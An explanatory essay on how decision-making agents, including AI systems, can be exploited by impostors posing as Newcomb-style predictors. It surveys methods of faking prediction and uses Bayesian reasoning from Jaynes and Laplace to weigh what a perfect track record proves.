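# How AI agents can resist fake oracles and con artists who pose as reliable predictors

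## What is the worry about fake predictors?

Decision theory studies how an agent, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. For more than half a century, much of the field has focused on an imaginary predictor that foresees what the agent will choose and hands out money according to the forecast. Philosophers find the predictor useful because rules of choice that agree almost everywhere else recommend different choices when it is involved. Under some of the rules that do well in these cases, the agent gives up money, a sure $1,000 in one famous case and $100 in another, because it trusts the predictor's powers and its word. But anyone can claim such powers, so an agent that follows one of these rules may also give money to impostors. The problem of fake predictors is how an agent can cooperate with real predictors without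 losing money to people who imitate them.

### Newcomb's problem and the counterfactual mugging

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard case. Robert Nozick first analysed it in a philosophy paper in 1969, and Martin Gardner's column took it to the readers of Scientific American in 1973, according to the encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's problem*. The version that matters most for the argument about fakes is from *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality. In it, a predictor called Omega sets down two boxes, A and B, and flies away. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would one-box, and nothing otherwise. In the 100 games observed so far, box B was empty for everyone who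 took both boxes and held the million for everyone who took only box B.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Suppose the agent thinks Omega is right 99% of the time, whichever way the choice goes. Then the expected takings are:

- box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

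So EDT takes one box, and by a wide margin. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act that causes the best expected results, and here the sum looks quite different. Omega has already left, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. Write *q* for the probability that box B is full. The agent may not know *q*, but it is the same number for both acts:

- box B alone: *q* × $1,000,000
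- both boxes: *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of *q*, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. In 2008 Yudkowsky described this as the dominant view among decision theorists and objected that people who follow it predictably leave with less money. The standard reply, which Yudkowsky quotes from the philosopher James Joyce, is that the million was never available to a two-boxer.

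Both camps agree that an agent that learns of the game before Omega examines it should bind itself to one-boxing if it can, because the binding would then cause Omega to fill the box. Yudkowsky points out that an AI with access to its own source code could do this easily. Updateless decision theory (UDT) extends the idea to a general rule that applies even when the agent didn't foresee the game. The agent chooses the policy that looks best under its prior, the probabilities it held before it observed anything, and follows that policy whatever it later observes.

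The hardest case for this rule comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. The agent had no warning of the game and will never meet Omega again, so it gains nothing by paying now. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Nesov stipulates that Omega is known to be "absolutely honest and trustworthy".

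A commenter on Nesov's post tried the scheme on the other readers. Posing as Omega, the commenter said that a coin had just come up tails and asked everyone for $100. One reader replied, "I don't believe you," and another said that the message gave no reason to believe it.

### The con man objection

In October 2012, a contributor to LessWrong, the online forum that hosts both of those pieces, turned much the same thought into a serious objection. The post, *Is Omega Impossible?*, opens with a different complaint, that Newcomb's problem may contradict itself, like a problem that begins "assume 2 + 2 = 5". Commenters soon rebutted this by pointing out that Omega does not have to be infallible, or even close to it.

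One commenter in *Is Omega Impossible?* calculated that if Omega is right only 75% of the time, one-boxing still yields $750,000 on average, against $251,000 for two-boxing. The break-even accuracy is barely above 50%. Another commenter quoted the forum's reference page, which describes a version of the game run by a skilled psychologist with 65% accuracy instead of Omega. The poster conceded that the problem doesn't depend on mysterious powers.

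The poster made a better argument in the comments, and it has little to do with physics. Millions of people have watched a magician produce a signed card from an envelope that seemed to be sealed all along. They conclude that there was a trick, usually without knowing what it was, rather than that the magician broke the laws of nature. By the same reasoning, an agent should suspect a trick when it meets a stranger with two boxes and a spotless record. The poster called 100 correct predictions out of 100 "PATHETIC evidence" that a predictor isn't a con man, which is understandable, since a competent con man would arrange to have exactly that record. A less perfect record would not reassure the poster much either, because someone clever enough to fake 100% could fake 75% to seem "constrained by real limits".

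The poster then applied this to machines. An AI is far more likely to be offered Newcomb's boxes by stage magicians like Penn and Teller, or by a fraudster like Bernard Madoff, than by a superintelligence. Its designers should therefore consider how much evidence it should require before concluding that it is dealing with Omega. If they simply code it to accept Omega, it will also accept people who are faking Omega. *Is Omega Impossible?* describes these fakers as "(nearly) infinitely more present than true Omegas".

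"Nearly infinitely" is an exaggeration. How rare genuine predictors are depends a good deal on how much ability we require of them. One commenter reported guessing people's answers to Newcomb-like problems slightly better than chance, which is already a limited kind of prediction. But it seems hard to dispute that con artists outnumber predictors like the Omega of the thought experiment, since con artists are common and nobody has yet met an Omega.

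The poster also argued that any estimate of Omega's reliability needs a large allowance for tricks the agent has not thought of, and illustrated this with a half-remembered story about the physicist Richard Feynman. A NASA engineer told Feynman that the probability of a rocket motor exploding on take-off was "epsilon", and Feynman asked what number epsilon was and how the engineer had arrived at it. If an agent examines the boxes, finds no hidden slot and declares the predictor genuine, it has ruled out only the slots it knew how to look for.

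The poster would still take only box B if Omega were a conjuror who could slip the million in or out after the choice, because anyone who plays along gets the money. CDT would also recommend taking only box B, because in that version the choice causes the contents of the box. Newcomb's problem, as usually told, is therefore a rather poor illustration of the danger, since the swindler gives a million dollars to anyone who is fooled. The danger is clearer if box B was never going to hold anything, and clearest in the counterfactual mugging, where an impostor needs only the story and an agent disposed to pay, and doesn't need a million dollars, a coin or any ability to predict.

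### The case for leaving the thought experiment alone

Most of the other commenters were unpersuaded, and they had good arguments on the question they were answering. One wrote in *Is Omega Impossible?* that Omega problems are idealised tests for weaknesses in formal decision theories, especially where agents have to model themselves and each other, and that nobody poses them to prepare an AI for meeting Omega. Another compared this to mathematics, where one picks the simplest object that has the feature one wants to study. Physics teaching works the same way. Students solve problems with frictionless pulleys before they learn to account for friction, and objecting that all pulleys have friction is correct but doesn't help them understand pulleys. Omega's perfection also stops people from avoiding the problem by answering that they would outwit the predictor. That answer is about as unhelpful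 as responding to the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five) by saying that one would blow up the track.

The most direct reply was that "nobody is proposing building an AI that can't recognize a con-man". Its author argued that even if every Omega anyone ever meets is a fraud, the case of a genuine Omega would still matter, because an algorithm that might end up deciding the future of the universe should not break down on edge cases.

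These replies drew on a norm that the forum had debated six months earlier. In *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical*, TimS (2012) asked people to stop challenging the premises of thought experiments, and used an example from law teaching. Bob burns down a house with Charlie inside, sincerely believing that salt thrown over the shoulder protects the occupants. Under the US Model Penal Code's definition, Bob did not kill Charlie *knowingly*, because he was not aware that the fire would kill. A student who objects that no jury would believe Bob is right about juries, but has changed the subject from what "knowingly" means to how to prove a state of mind in court. TimS later softened the request, asking only that people notice and justify a change of subject.

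The softer version seems right, and the con man objection can meet it. Several people who replied to TimS in *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* thought that some hypotheticals assume too much. One noted that many, perhaps most, require the reader to accept "an unreasonable epistemic state", such as simply trusting that Omega is telling the truth. Another described a quiz of about a hundred trolley problems whose instructions said to treat every stated fact as certain, however far-fetched the chain of events. This reader complained that a morality without the thought "I might be wrong about this" leads to horrible outcomes. *A note on hypotheticals* (PhilGoetz, 2009) offers an older test that does some justice to both sides. It advises readers to ignore any detail of a story that the theory under test does not use, but adds that a solution is useful only if it still solves the original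 problem once someone maps it back. Con men are irrelevant if the original problem is a philosopher's question of whether EDT or CDT is correct, but they are a large part of the problem for someone designing an agent that will deal with strangers.

So the replies refute the poster's claim that problems about Omega are nearly useless, but not the poster's other claim. Surely nobody *intends* to build an AI that cannot recognise a con man, but that does not explain how to build one that can.

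### What the idealisation removes

One commenter in *Is Omega Impossible?* defended the thought experiment by pointing out that it assumes the agent is sure Omega is honest and reliable, so the difficulty of coming to believe in Omega doesn't arise. In real life, a decision like this has two stages. The agent first works out how likely the stranger's description of the game is to be true, given everything it has seen, and then decides what to do given that probability. Newcomb's problem sets the probability at or near certainty and covers only the second stage, so an agent could get that stage exactly right and still lose money to every fraud it met.

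An agent could have good reason for such certainty in a world that one commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* described, where Omega is "a known feature of the environment" and people have long seen it keep promises of this type. Trusting Omega there would be no stranger than trusting a bank. In our world, an agent meets an unfamiliar visitor with an unusual story. Another commenter in the same discussion thought that anyone who seemed to be meeting Omega should first consider whether they had gone insane.

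The reply about recognising con men more or less assumes that ordinary weighing of evidence can handle the first stage and decision theory the second. That split may work for agents that update on what they see and then choose. It is less clearly available to UDT, which chooses its policy using its prior. That prior includes the honest Omega alongside every impostor and Nomega, an imagined predictor that rewards agents for refusing to pay Omega.

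### Ability, honesty and what to do in the meantime

In the thought experiment, the agent is certain that Omega is a perfect predictor and that Omega is not malevolent and does not lie. *My Fundamental Question About Omega* (2010), another LessWrong post, lists both assumptions. A real stranger might have either trait without the other. The table shows what a trusting agent gains or loses, compared with a suspicious one, in each of the two games.

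| The stranger | Taking box B alone instead of both | A policy of paying the $100 instead of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| predicts perfectly and keeps its word | gains $999,000 | gains $4,950 on average |
| keeps its word but only guesses | loses $1,000 | loses $50 on average |
| lies: box B is always empty, and there was no coin | loses $1,000 | loses $100 |

The middle row describes a sincere person who can't predict. This person really does fill boxes and toss coins, but the guesses have no connection with what the agent will do, so the agent gains nothing from its sacrifice. In the bottom row, it makes no difference to the victim whether the lying stranger can predict. But a liar who can predict is more dangerous than one who can't, because it can pick out the agents who will pay and approach only them.

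A good score doesn't prove that a predictor can predict a given agent's choice. One commenter in *Is Omega Impossible?* observed that a predictor could beat chance by asking people what they will do and believing them, since some people are honest. The right response to that predictor is to promise to take one box and then take both. The agent needs to know whether the forecast would match whatever it chooses, including what it chooses once it has some idea of the method.

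Different evidence bears on the two traits. A list of correct forecasts is evidence of ability but does very little to show that the money exists. In Newcomb's problem, a record of real players who left with a million would be evidence of both. A payout in the counterfactual mugging is weaker evidence. An observer may watch someone collect $10,000 on heads, but nobody sees what that person would have done on tails, which is the only thing Omega was supposed to have predicted.

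The third question is what to do while unsure of either trait. An agent can seldom settle the other two questions before it has to answer, and declining can lose money too. Taking both boxes out of suspicion gives up $999,000 if Omega was genuine, while trusting a fake with an empty box loses $1,000. Those figures would favor a fairly credulous agent if they were reliable, but they come from the stranger, and an impostor can quote any prize.

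## How can someone who cannot predict appear to do so?

A predictor's record is a list of games in which the contents of box B matched what the player took. Foresight can produce those matches, but an impostor can produce them without it by changing the box to match the choice, steering the player's choice to match the box, hiring the players, hiding the failures, or relying on most people choosing alike. Some of these methods require little more than a mailing list, while others take years of practice.

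### Changing the box after the choice

*Is Omega Impossible?* describes this method using the trick with the signed card, in which the magician pushes the card into the envelope through a razor slit. With Newcomb's boxes, the impostor would close box B in full view and announce that nobody will touch it again. After the player chooses, the impostor would secretly add or remove the money before the player looks inside.

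Trick Supply sells a magic prop for faking prediction, *Newcomb's Paradox*, with an explanation by its inventor. Box A holds a $1 coin, and box B is supposed to hold $2 for anyone who leaves box A alone. A hidden mechanism connects the boxes, so that emptying box A also empties box B. The magician can repeat the trick any number of times and will always seem to have foreseen the choice. The inventor points out that the magician isn't needed, since the audience sees only that greedy players find box B empty and modest ones find it full.

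The impostor needs time to act between the choice and the opening of the box, and a natural way of staging the game provides it. An undated blog post, *Omega and Derren Brown*, asks whether a stage mentalist could perform Newcomb's problem with a £10 note in the transparent box and £100 in the opaque one. In its script, the volunteer announces a choice and only then opens the opaque box. That order gives a conjuror a few seconds to act, though a philosopher would see nothing wrong with it.

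People are bad at noticing what happens in those seconds. In *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose* (Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues, 2013), a professional magician performed for 31 people recruited in a shopping mall. In the last trick, each spectator chose a number, which turned out to be on a piece of paper the magician was holding. The magician had written it there after hearing it. None of the 31 detected this or any other sleight of hand in the routine, although they all knew they were watching a magician.

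### Confederates and hidden failures

An impostor with no skill at conjuring can recruit friends as the earlier players. The impostor tells each friend what to take, fills box B to match, and lets the audience watch. The resulting record is perfect, and it can include as many one-boxers and two-boxers as the impostor likes. A crowd of people leaving with a million dollars each would be impressive evidence that the money exists, but it costs very little to stage, because the friends can return the money afterward for the impostor to reuse. The first player who isn't a friend may find box B empty whatever they choose. *Omega and Derren Brown* addresses this problem by having the mentalist choose the volunteer in a way that reassures everyone that there are no stooges.

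Another method uses real forecasts and real strangers, and hides only the failures. Suppose an impostor writes to 1,024 people about whether a certain share price will rise or fall in the coming week. Half of them get the forecast "rise" and the other half get "fall". At the end of the week, the impostor drops the 512 people who received the wrong forecast and writes to the rest, again sending opposite forecasts to the two halves. The number of people who have seen nothing but correct forecasts shrinks like this:

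| Rounds completed | People who have seen only correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 512 |
| 2 | 256 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 |

After ten weeks and 2,046 messages, one person has received ten correct forecasts in a row. That person may reason that someone guessing at random would manage this only once in 1,024 attempts. The figure is right for a recipient picked in advance, but the scheme guarantees that somebody will see a perfect run, and only that person hears the sales pitch. Each message arrived before the event and none was altered, so the recipient could check all ten and find nothing wrong. The evidence of the scam is the wrong forecasts in other people's mailboxes. An impostor who wants more customers can stop after seven rounds and approach the eight people who have seen only correct forecasts.

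An impostor can use the same trick with boxes by guessing at random in many sessions, filming them all, and showing only the best one. But each extra correct guess doubles the number of sessions needed. A run of 20 takes more than a million sessions, and a run of 100, like Omega's, would take about 10^30. Selection alone therefore cannot produce Omega's record if the players are evenly split between the two choices, but it becomes feasible when most players choose the same way.

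### Exploiting a lopsided base rate

If 95% of players take one box, an impostor who always predicts "one box" will be right 95% of the time. The impostor can also show a perfect record by running many sessions and reporting only one in which every prediction was correct. In a session of 100 players, the chance that all of them take one box is 0.95^100, or about 1 in 169. An impostor who runs 300 sessions therefore has a better than 80% chance of at least one perfect session.

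The philosopher Isaac Levi identified the underlying problem in *Newcomb's Many Problems* (1975). A predictor can be right about nearly all players without being right about nearly all of those who make each choice. In the example, the impostor is right about 100% of the one-boxers and 0% of the two-boxers. EDT needs these two figures separately, and an agent that uses the overall 95% for both gets the wrong answer:

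- using 95% for both choices: $950,000 for box B alone, $51,000 for both boxes
- using the true figures: $1,000,000 for box B alone, $1,001,000 for both boxes

Box B is full whatever the player does, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes once it has the right numbers. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) reports Levi's conclusion that Newcomb's problem has no determinate solution when it specifies only overall accuracy. Neal, a statistician, replies that it is natural to require the same accuracy for both choices. That requirement makes the puzzle solvable, but it doesn't help an agent that has heard a single percentage from a stranger. The record in Yudkowsky's version is more useful because box B was empty for everyone who took both boxes, though the number of such players would matter.

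The cheapest way to fake prediction is to always predict that people will take both boxes. If nearly everyone does, the impostor is right nearly every time and never has to put a million dollars in a box.

A slightly more sophisticated impostor sorts players into groups. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) about an oracle called Cassandra who is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, and she is. Philosophy students in the story overwhelmingly take both boxes, so Neal points out that the contestant can work out that box B is empty before she chooses.

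An impostor who sorts players into groups can also pass a check of the accuracy for each choice. Imagine two equally large groups. In one, 90% of people take one box, and in the other, 90% take both. An impostor who looks only at the group will be right about 90% of the one-boxers and 90% of the two-boxers. This is a kind of forecasting, and it would be useful to an insurance company. But the contents of box B depend entirely on the player's group, so a last-minute change of mind doesn't affect them. Neal adds that the 99% figure may not apply to an unusual member of a group. Cassandra could keep her overall score without having any idea what a contestant who used to be a military intelligence officer would do.

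### Steering the choice

A *force* is a technique magicians use to covertly influence what a spectator chooses or what follows from the choice. *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, a paper on forcing and free will, says magicians often use forces to create an illusion of precognition. *What the Neuroscience and Psychology of Magic Reveal about Misinformation* explains that some forces guarantee the result, while others only make it more likely.

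*Would you be impressed*, a paper on magic and chatbots, gives an example of the first sort. A magician who wants to keep the red cards asks, "Which color is safe: red or black?" If the spectator answers "red", the magician takes "safe" to mean safe from being thrown away, and keeps the red cards. If the spectator answers "black", the magician takes it to mean safe from being picked, and throws the black cards away. The magician keeps the red cards either way, even though the spectator answered freely.

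In Newcomb's problem, the impostor would fill box B or leave it empty, and then nudge the player towards the matching choice. Nudging everyone towards taking both boxes would be cheapest, because the impostor would never have to put money in box B. A camera pointed at box B would show nothing suspicious, because nobody touches it after the prediction.

The magician in the experiment by Shalom and colleagues used two forces, techniques that only raise the odds that a spectator will choose a particular card. In one, the magician flicked through the deck, left one card visible for slightly longer than the others, and asked the spectator to remember a card. In the other, the magician timed the handling of the deck so that the right card reached the spectator's fingers just as they picked. The first force worked on 14 of the 31 people and the second on 17. When a force failed, the magician produced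 the chosen card anyway by sleight of hand, and so had a perfect record.

Spectators also rated how much someone had manipulated each choice. The ratings, rescaled to run from 0 (free) to 1 (forced), averaged 0.14 when the force had worked and 0.11 when it had not, which is not a significant difference. In a laboratory follow-up, 20 volunteers chose the card that was visible longest 21% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. They were somewhat better than the spectators at noticing the influence, but many forced choices still felt free. So a player's sense of having chosen freely is poor evidence that nobody steered the choice.

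It would presumably be harder to steer someone's choice between one box and two than their choice of a card. People have no reason to prefer the seven of clubs, but many have firm opinions about Newcomb's problem.

### Asking people, or making no prediction at all

A predictor that asks players what they will choose and believes them is right as often as they answer truthfully. If 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers answer honestly, it is right 80% of the time for each choice. A commenter on *Is Omega Impossible?* described an online version that reads what people have written about the problem. Someone who has written only in favor of one-boxing, and who knows the predictor relied on those writings, can then take both boxes. In both versions the track record is genuine, but the prediction is based on what the player said or wrote, so it would miss a later change of mind.

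A fake predictor can also skip forecasting altogether. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran Newcomb's problem with real money and 1,305 participants. Box A held $1, and box B held $3 if an "AI system" had predicted that the participant would take only box B. No system predicted anything. In the first study, the program gave the forecast "one box" for everyone, and 41 of 100 people took one box, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel supposedly decided the contents. The forecast was right 41% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, and everyone who took one box gave up $1 and gained nothing in return.

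The participants had no information about the AI's accuracy, but they assumed that it could predict their choices to some degree. In the second study, people estimated that the AI would match their own choice about 62 times in 100, and that a random generator would do so about 50 times. Some of them had first chatted with a language model instructed to make them feel understood and to end by announcing that it knew what they would do next. The chat made hardly any difference, so the words "AI system" seem to have been enough to make people expect some accuracy.

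The fourth study is more worrying because the fake predictor appeared to improve. Participants played five rounds and saw the forecast after each one. The forecast was always "one box" for half of them and always "both boxes" for the other half, yet overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that box B was always empty for the second group, and more of them learned to take both boxes to get the dollar. Either way, an observer who saw only the rising score might well conclude that the system was learning to predict its players.

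### Mackie's survey of explanations

In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Mackie goes through the possible explanations for the success of a Newcomb predictor, whom he calls "the seer", and considers what the player could sensibly do under each one.

In several of the explanations, the contents of the box depend on the player's choice. The seer might always put the money in and remove it through a trapdoor when the player reaches for the other box. The choice might cause the earlier prediction, if causes can work backwards in time. Or the same player might play repeatedly, so that the seer learns from earlier rounds. None of these cases is a paradox, because taking both boxes makes the player lose the larger prize, immediately or in later rounds.

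Other explanations leave the player with nothing to decide, so advice about what to choose is pointless. A seer who hypnotises players into making the choice the seer predicted will have an excellent record, and so will one with an infallible science of psychology. Mackie also considers sheer luck, hypnosis that a player can occasionally resist, and a science of psychology that a player can occasionally fool. A player who really is free in one of these cases should take both boxes, because the seer's past success doesn't constrain this particular choice. Mackie thought that if players could fool the seer systematically, the best plan would be to seem committed to taking one box and then take both at the last minute.

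Each explanation gives up part of the intended story: a box whose contents are already settled, a player who is free to choose, or a forecast that can be trusted for this player. Mackie concluded that "no conceivable kind of situation" satisfies the whole of the intended specification. *Against Newcomb* (2025), a blog post, defends a similar view with a dilemma. If the mechanism that links the prediction to the choice works regardless of what the player thinks, the player has no decision to make. If the player's thinking can still change the outcome, the player cannot know in advance that the prediction will match. Anyone who believes they are facing Newcomb's problem should therefore reconsider that belief.

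The second half of that dilemma seems to overlook a predictor that simulates the player's thinking in advance. The thinking would then affect the choice, and the forecast would still match it. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of people would require such a simulation, which is beyond present technology, but that sorting people into groups could give moderate accuracy today. Moderate accuracy is enough to make EDT and CDT disagree, so Mackie's conclusion looks too strong unless the specification demands a nearly perfect predictor. The survey is still useful to an agent that meets a stranger with two boxes, since trapdoors and luck are much more common than predictors that simulate people's thinking.

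### What would expose each method

| Method | Record it produces | Does box B track the agent's choice? | Observation that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the box after the choice | Perfect for both choices, at any length | Yes, because the choice causes the contents | The contents change between the prediction and the opening |
| Using confederates | Perfect for both choices | No | The matches stop when strangers play |
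| Showing only the successes | Perfect, but usually short | No | The complete list of games includes many failures |
| Always predicting the common choice | As accurate as that choice is common | No, the contents are always the same | The forecast is wrong for everyone who makes the rarer choice |
| Sorting players into groups | Can be equally good for both choices | No, it tracks the agent's group | Members of one group find the same contents whatever they take |
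| Steering the choice | Better than chance, or perfect with a backup trick | No, the choice tracks the box | Accuracy falls when players choose out of the impostor's reach |
| Asking people what they will do | As accurate as the players are truthful | No, it tracks what the agent said | A player says one thing, does the other, and the forecast is wrong |
| Making no prediction | None, or close to chance, though it may rise with repeated play | No | The forecasts are missing, random or identical for every player |

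## How much does a record of correct predictions prove?

A conjuror who changes box B after the choice is right every time, and so is an impostor whose players are all confederates. An agent should therefore expect a perfect record from a competent cheat at least as much as from a real predictor. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows what such a record is worth. For any two hypotheses:

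posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probabilities of the two hypotheses before the evidence is considered. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't change the odds.

### Three explanations of a perfect record

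Suppose an agent watches a stranger make a series of correct forecasts and considers three explanations. The priors are invented, but the argument depends only on their rough proportions.

- Genuine: the stranger can predict and is right 99% of the time. Prior: one in a million.
- Trick: the stranger is cheating and is always right. Prior: one in a thousand.
- Chance: the stranger is guessing and is right half the time. Prior: everything else, about 99.9%.

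If we set aside the possibility of a trick, each correct forecast is 1.98 times as probable from a real predictor as from a guesser (0.99 / 0.5). Twenty correct forecasts multiply the odds by 1.98^20, or about 858,000, which brings the prior odds of a million to one against a real predictor close to even. After 40, the odds are about 735,000 to one in favor of a real predictor.

Once we include the possibility of cheating again, a correct forecast is 0.99 / 1 = 0.99 times as probable from a real predictor as from a cheat. The odds that the forecaster is a real predictor rather than a cheat start at 1 to 1,000, and each correct forecast lowers them slightly.

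| Correct forecasts in a row | Genuine, ignoring tricks | Genuine, allowing for tricks | Trick | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 46% | 0.082% | 99.8% | 0.095% |
| 40 | 99.9999% | 0.067% | 99.93% | almost zero |
| 100 | practically certain | 0.037% | 99.96% | almost zero |

The probability that the stranger is genuine peaks at 0.084% after 16 successes, then declines. It can never exceed about 0.1%, because the trick was a thousand times more probable at the start and makes each success at least as likely as a genuine predictor would. Even if a genuine predictor were infallible, the odds that the stranger is genuine rather than using the trick would stay at 1 to 1,000.

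A record of 100 correct predictions is overwhelming evidence against luck, but the LessWrong poster who called it pathetic evidence was right when the alternative is a con man. The first 16 successes make a genuine predictor more than 800 times as probable as before, but they raise the probability of a trick by an even larger factor. By then luck is almost ruled out, so further successes add little.

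### Mrs Stewart's telepathy scores

In *Queer uses for probability theory*, a chapter of *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes applied this reasoning to a famous claim of telepathy. The mathematician Samuel Soal tested Gloria Stewart in the 1940s by having her guess cards, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. Luck alone should have given about 7,420 hits in 37,100 guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal reported 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations above that.

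Stewart's hit rate was 25.4%, slightly above the 20% expected by chance. Over so many guesses, the data are about 10^136 times as probable if Stewart was telepathic to exactly that degree as they are under chance. If those were the only two possibilities, someone who gave telepathy any reasonable prior would end up practically certain of it. In Jaynes's calculation, the resulting probability has more than 100 nines after the decimal point before any other digit.

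Jaynes didn't believe it, and thought his disbelief needed explaining. Readers of Soal's work see only a published report of the guesses. Such a report could also result from record-keeping errors, a small mirror that the experimenters overlooked, the omission of Stewart's bad days, or fabrication. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", including the honest mistakes, and estimates that there are perhaps a hundred such explanations that are not too far-fetched.

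Write P_f for the prior probability of telepathy and L_f for the probability of the data if Stewart was telepathic. Let P_c and L_c be the same quantities for chance, and P_1, L_1, P_2, L_2 and so on those for the various deceptions. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(telepathy | data) = P_f L_f / (P_f L_f + P_c L_c + P_1 L_1 + P_2 L_2 + …)

L_c is so tiny that the chance term drops out. Jaynes then supposes that each kind of deception could produce the reported scores about as easily as real telepathy, so that L_1, L_2 and the rest all equal L_f. The common factor cancels:

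P(telepathy | data) = P_f / (P_f + P_1 + P_2 + …)

This is more than one half only if P_f is greater than P_1 + P_2 + …, which means the prior probability of the ability must be greater than the total prior probability of deception. For the reader to be nearly sure, it must be much greater. The number of guesses no longer appears in the formula, so another million would make no difference.

That condition is hard to meet. Jaynes gave extrasensory perception a prior of about 10^-10, so a hundred kinds of deception would have to average less than 10^-12 each, and Jaynes judged every one of them more probable than telepathy. But a prior here is the probability a reader assigns before seeing the scores, given whatever the reader knows about how the experimenters ran the tests. Experimenters can therefore lower the prior for deception by taking better precautions, but not by reporting better scores.

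Soal was cheating, although his precautions had looked excellent. *S.G. Soal* (Scott, 1988) describes his earlier experiments with another subject, Basil Shackleton. There were many witnesses, and after each session the experimenters posted handwritten copies of the score sheets to a Cambridge philosopher. Parapsychologists treated the results as conclusive evidence, and sceptics took about thirty years to discredit them. In 1978, Betty Markwick settled the matter by showing that Soal's lists of target cards repeated earlier sequences with extra digits inserted, and that the extra digits were nearly always hits.

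Stewart's records were no better. Donald West, who examined them with Markwick, writes in the Psi Encyclopedia article *Samuel George Soal* that most of the surviving score sheets are altered copies, some with crudely forged witness signatures. West regards Stewart as a victim of Soal's manipulation. In Newcomb's problem too, a stranger with two boxes might sincerely believe in a predictive power that only appears to exist because an assistant has been altering the score sheets.

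### What a liar has reason to say

Jaynes credits the main idea to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, whose *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) has a chapter on testimony. Laplace starts with an urn of 1,000 numbered tickets and a witness who lies one time in ten. Someone draws a ticket, and the witness announces number 79. The chance of drawing 79 was only 1 in 1,000, yet the report is 90% likely to be true. A liar with no preference could have named any of the 999 numbers that weren't drawn, so a false report of 79 was also unlikely.

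Laplace then fills the urn with 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness reports a white ball. The probability that the report is true is now 9/1008, or less than 1%. The witness is as honest as before, but nearly every draw is black, and the only way to lie about a black ball is to report a white one.

A motive has a similar effect. In the numbered-ticket example, the witness might stand to gain if people think that 79 came up. If a lying witness would name 79 one time in nine, instead of one time in 999, the probability that the report is true drops from 90% to 7.5%. Someone who poses as Omega resembles this witness much more than the disinterested one, because an impostor who wants the agent's money has one particular story to tell.

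Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, argues for trusting witnesses more. We know about most common events through testimony too, and those reports would not agree so well if witnesses were unreliable. A long run of consistent reports is therefore evidence for trusting witnesses, including one who reports something strange. In Palonen's model, the probability that a single report of an uncommon event is true approaches 50% as ordinary reports accumulate. It is still around 20% when three other reports of the same kind of event are known to be false.

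The model assumes that people are equally likely to be wrong about common and uncommon events, and Palonen doubts that anyone could justify a different assumption. That may be right for accidental errors, but Laplace's witness with a stake in number 79 seems to justify a different assumption for impostors. A stranger's truthful remarks about the weather are very weak evidence of whether they would lie to get $100.

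Laplace also considers two witnesses, one who tells the truth nine times in ten and one who does so seven times in ten. If both say that number 2 was drawn from an urn of 100 numbers, they are right with probability 2079/2080, because two independent liars would seldom name the same number. Laplace adds the condition that the witnesses have no "secret agreement". If they had agreed to name number 2 whenever they lied, and everything else stayed the same, the probability would be only 17.5%, so the word of many confederates can be weaker evidence than the word of one honest stranger.

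Laplace was willing to believe extraordinary things on the right evidence. He thought that if a man reports throwing a hundred dice that all landed on the same face, we should not believe him. If we saw it ourselves, we should accept it, but only after examining the circumstances and asking other people what they saw, to rule out hallucination and deception. For miracles, he thought the weight of testimony had to be "immense", and that without it, error or falsehood was the more likely explanation.

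### When more agreement lowers confidence

Laplace also thought that a unanimous court was very probably right, provided that no passion or prejudice affected all the judges at once. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates how much that proviso matters, with a police line-up as one example. The example assumes that the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before any witness appears. Its error rates come from an experiment with a staged crime. A witness fails to pick out a guilty suspect 48% of the time and picks out an innocent one 13.3% of the time. There is also a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous. If it is, every witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not.

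The next table applies their model to witnesses who all identify the suspect.

| Witnesses in agreement | Probability of guilt if bias is impossible | Probability of guilt with a 1% chance of bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 93.9% | 91.5% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 58.5% |
| 20 | practically certain | 50.0% |

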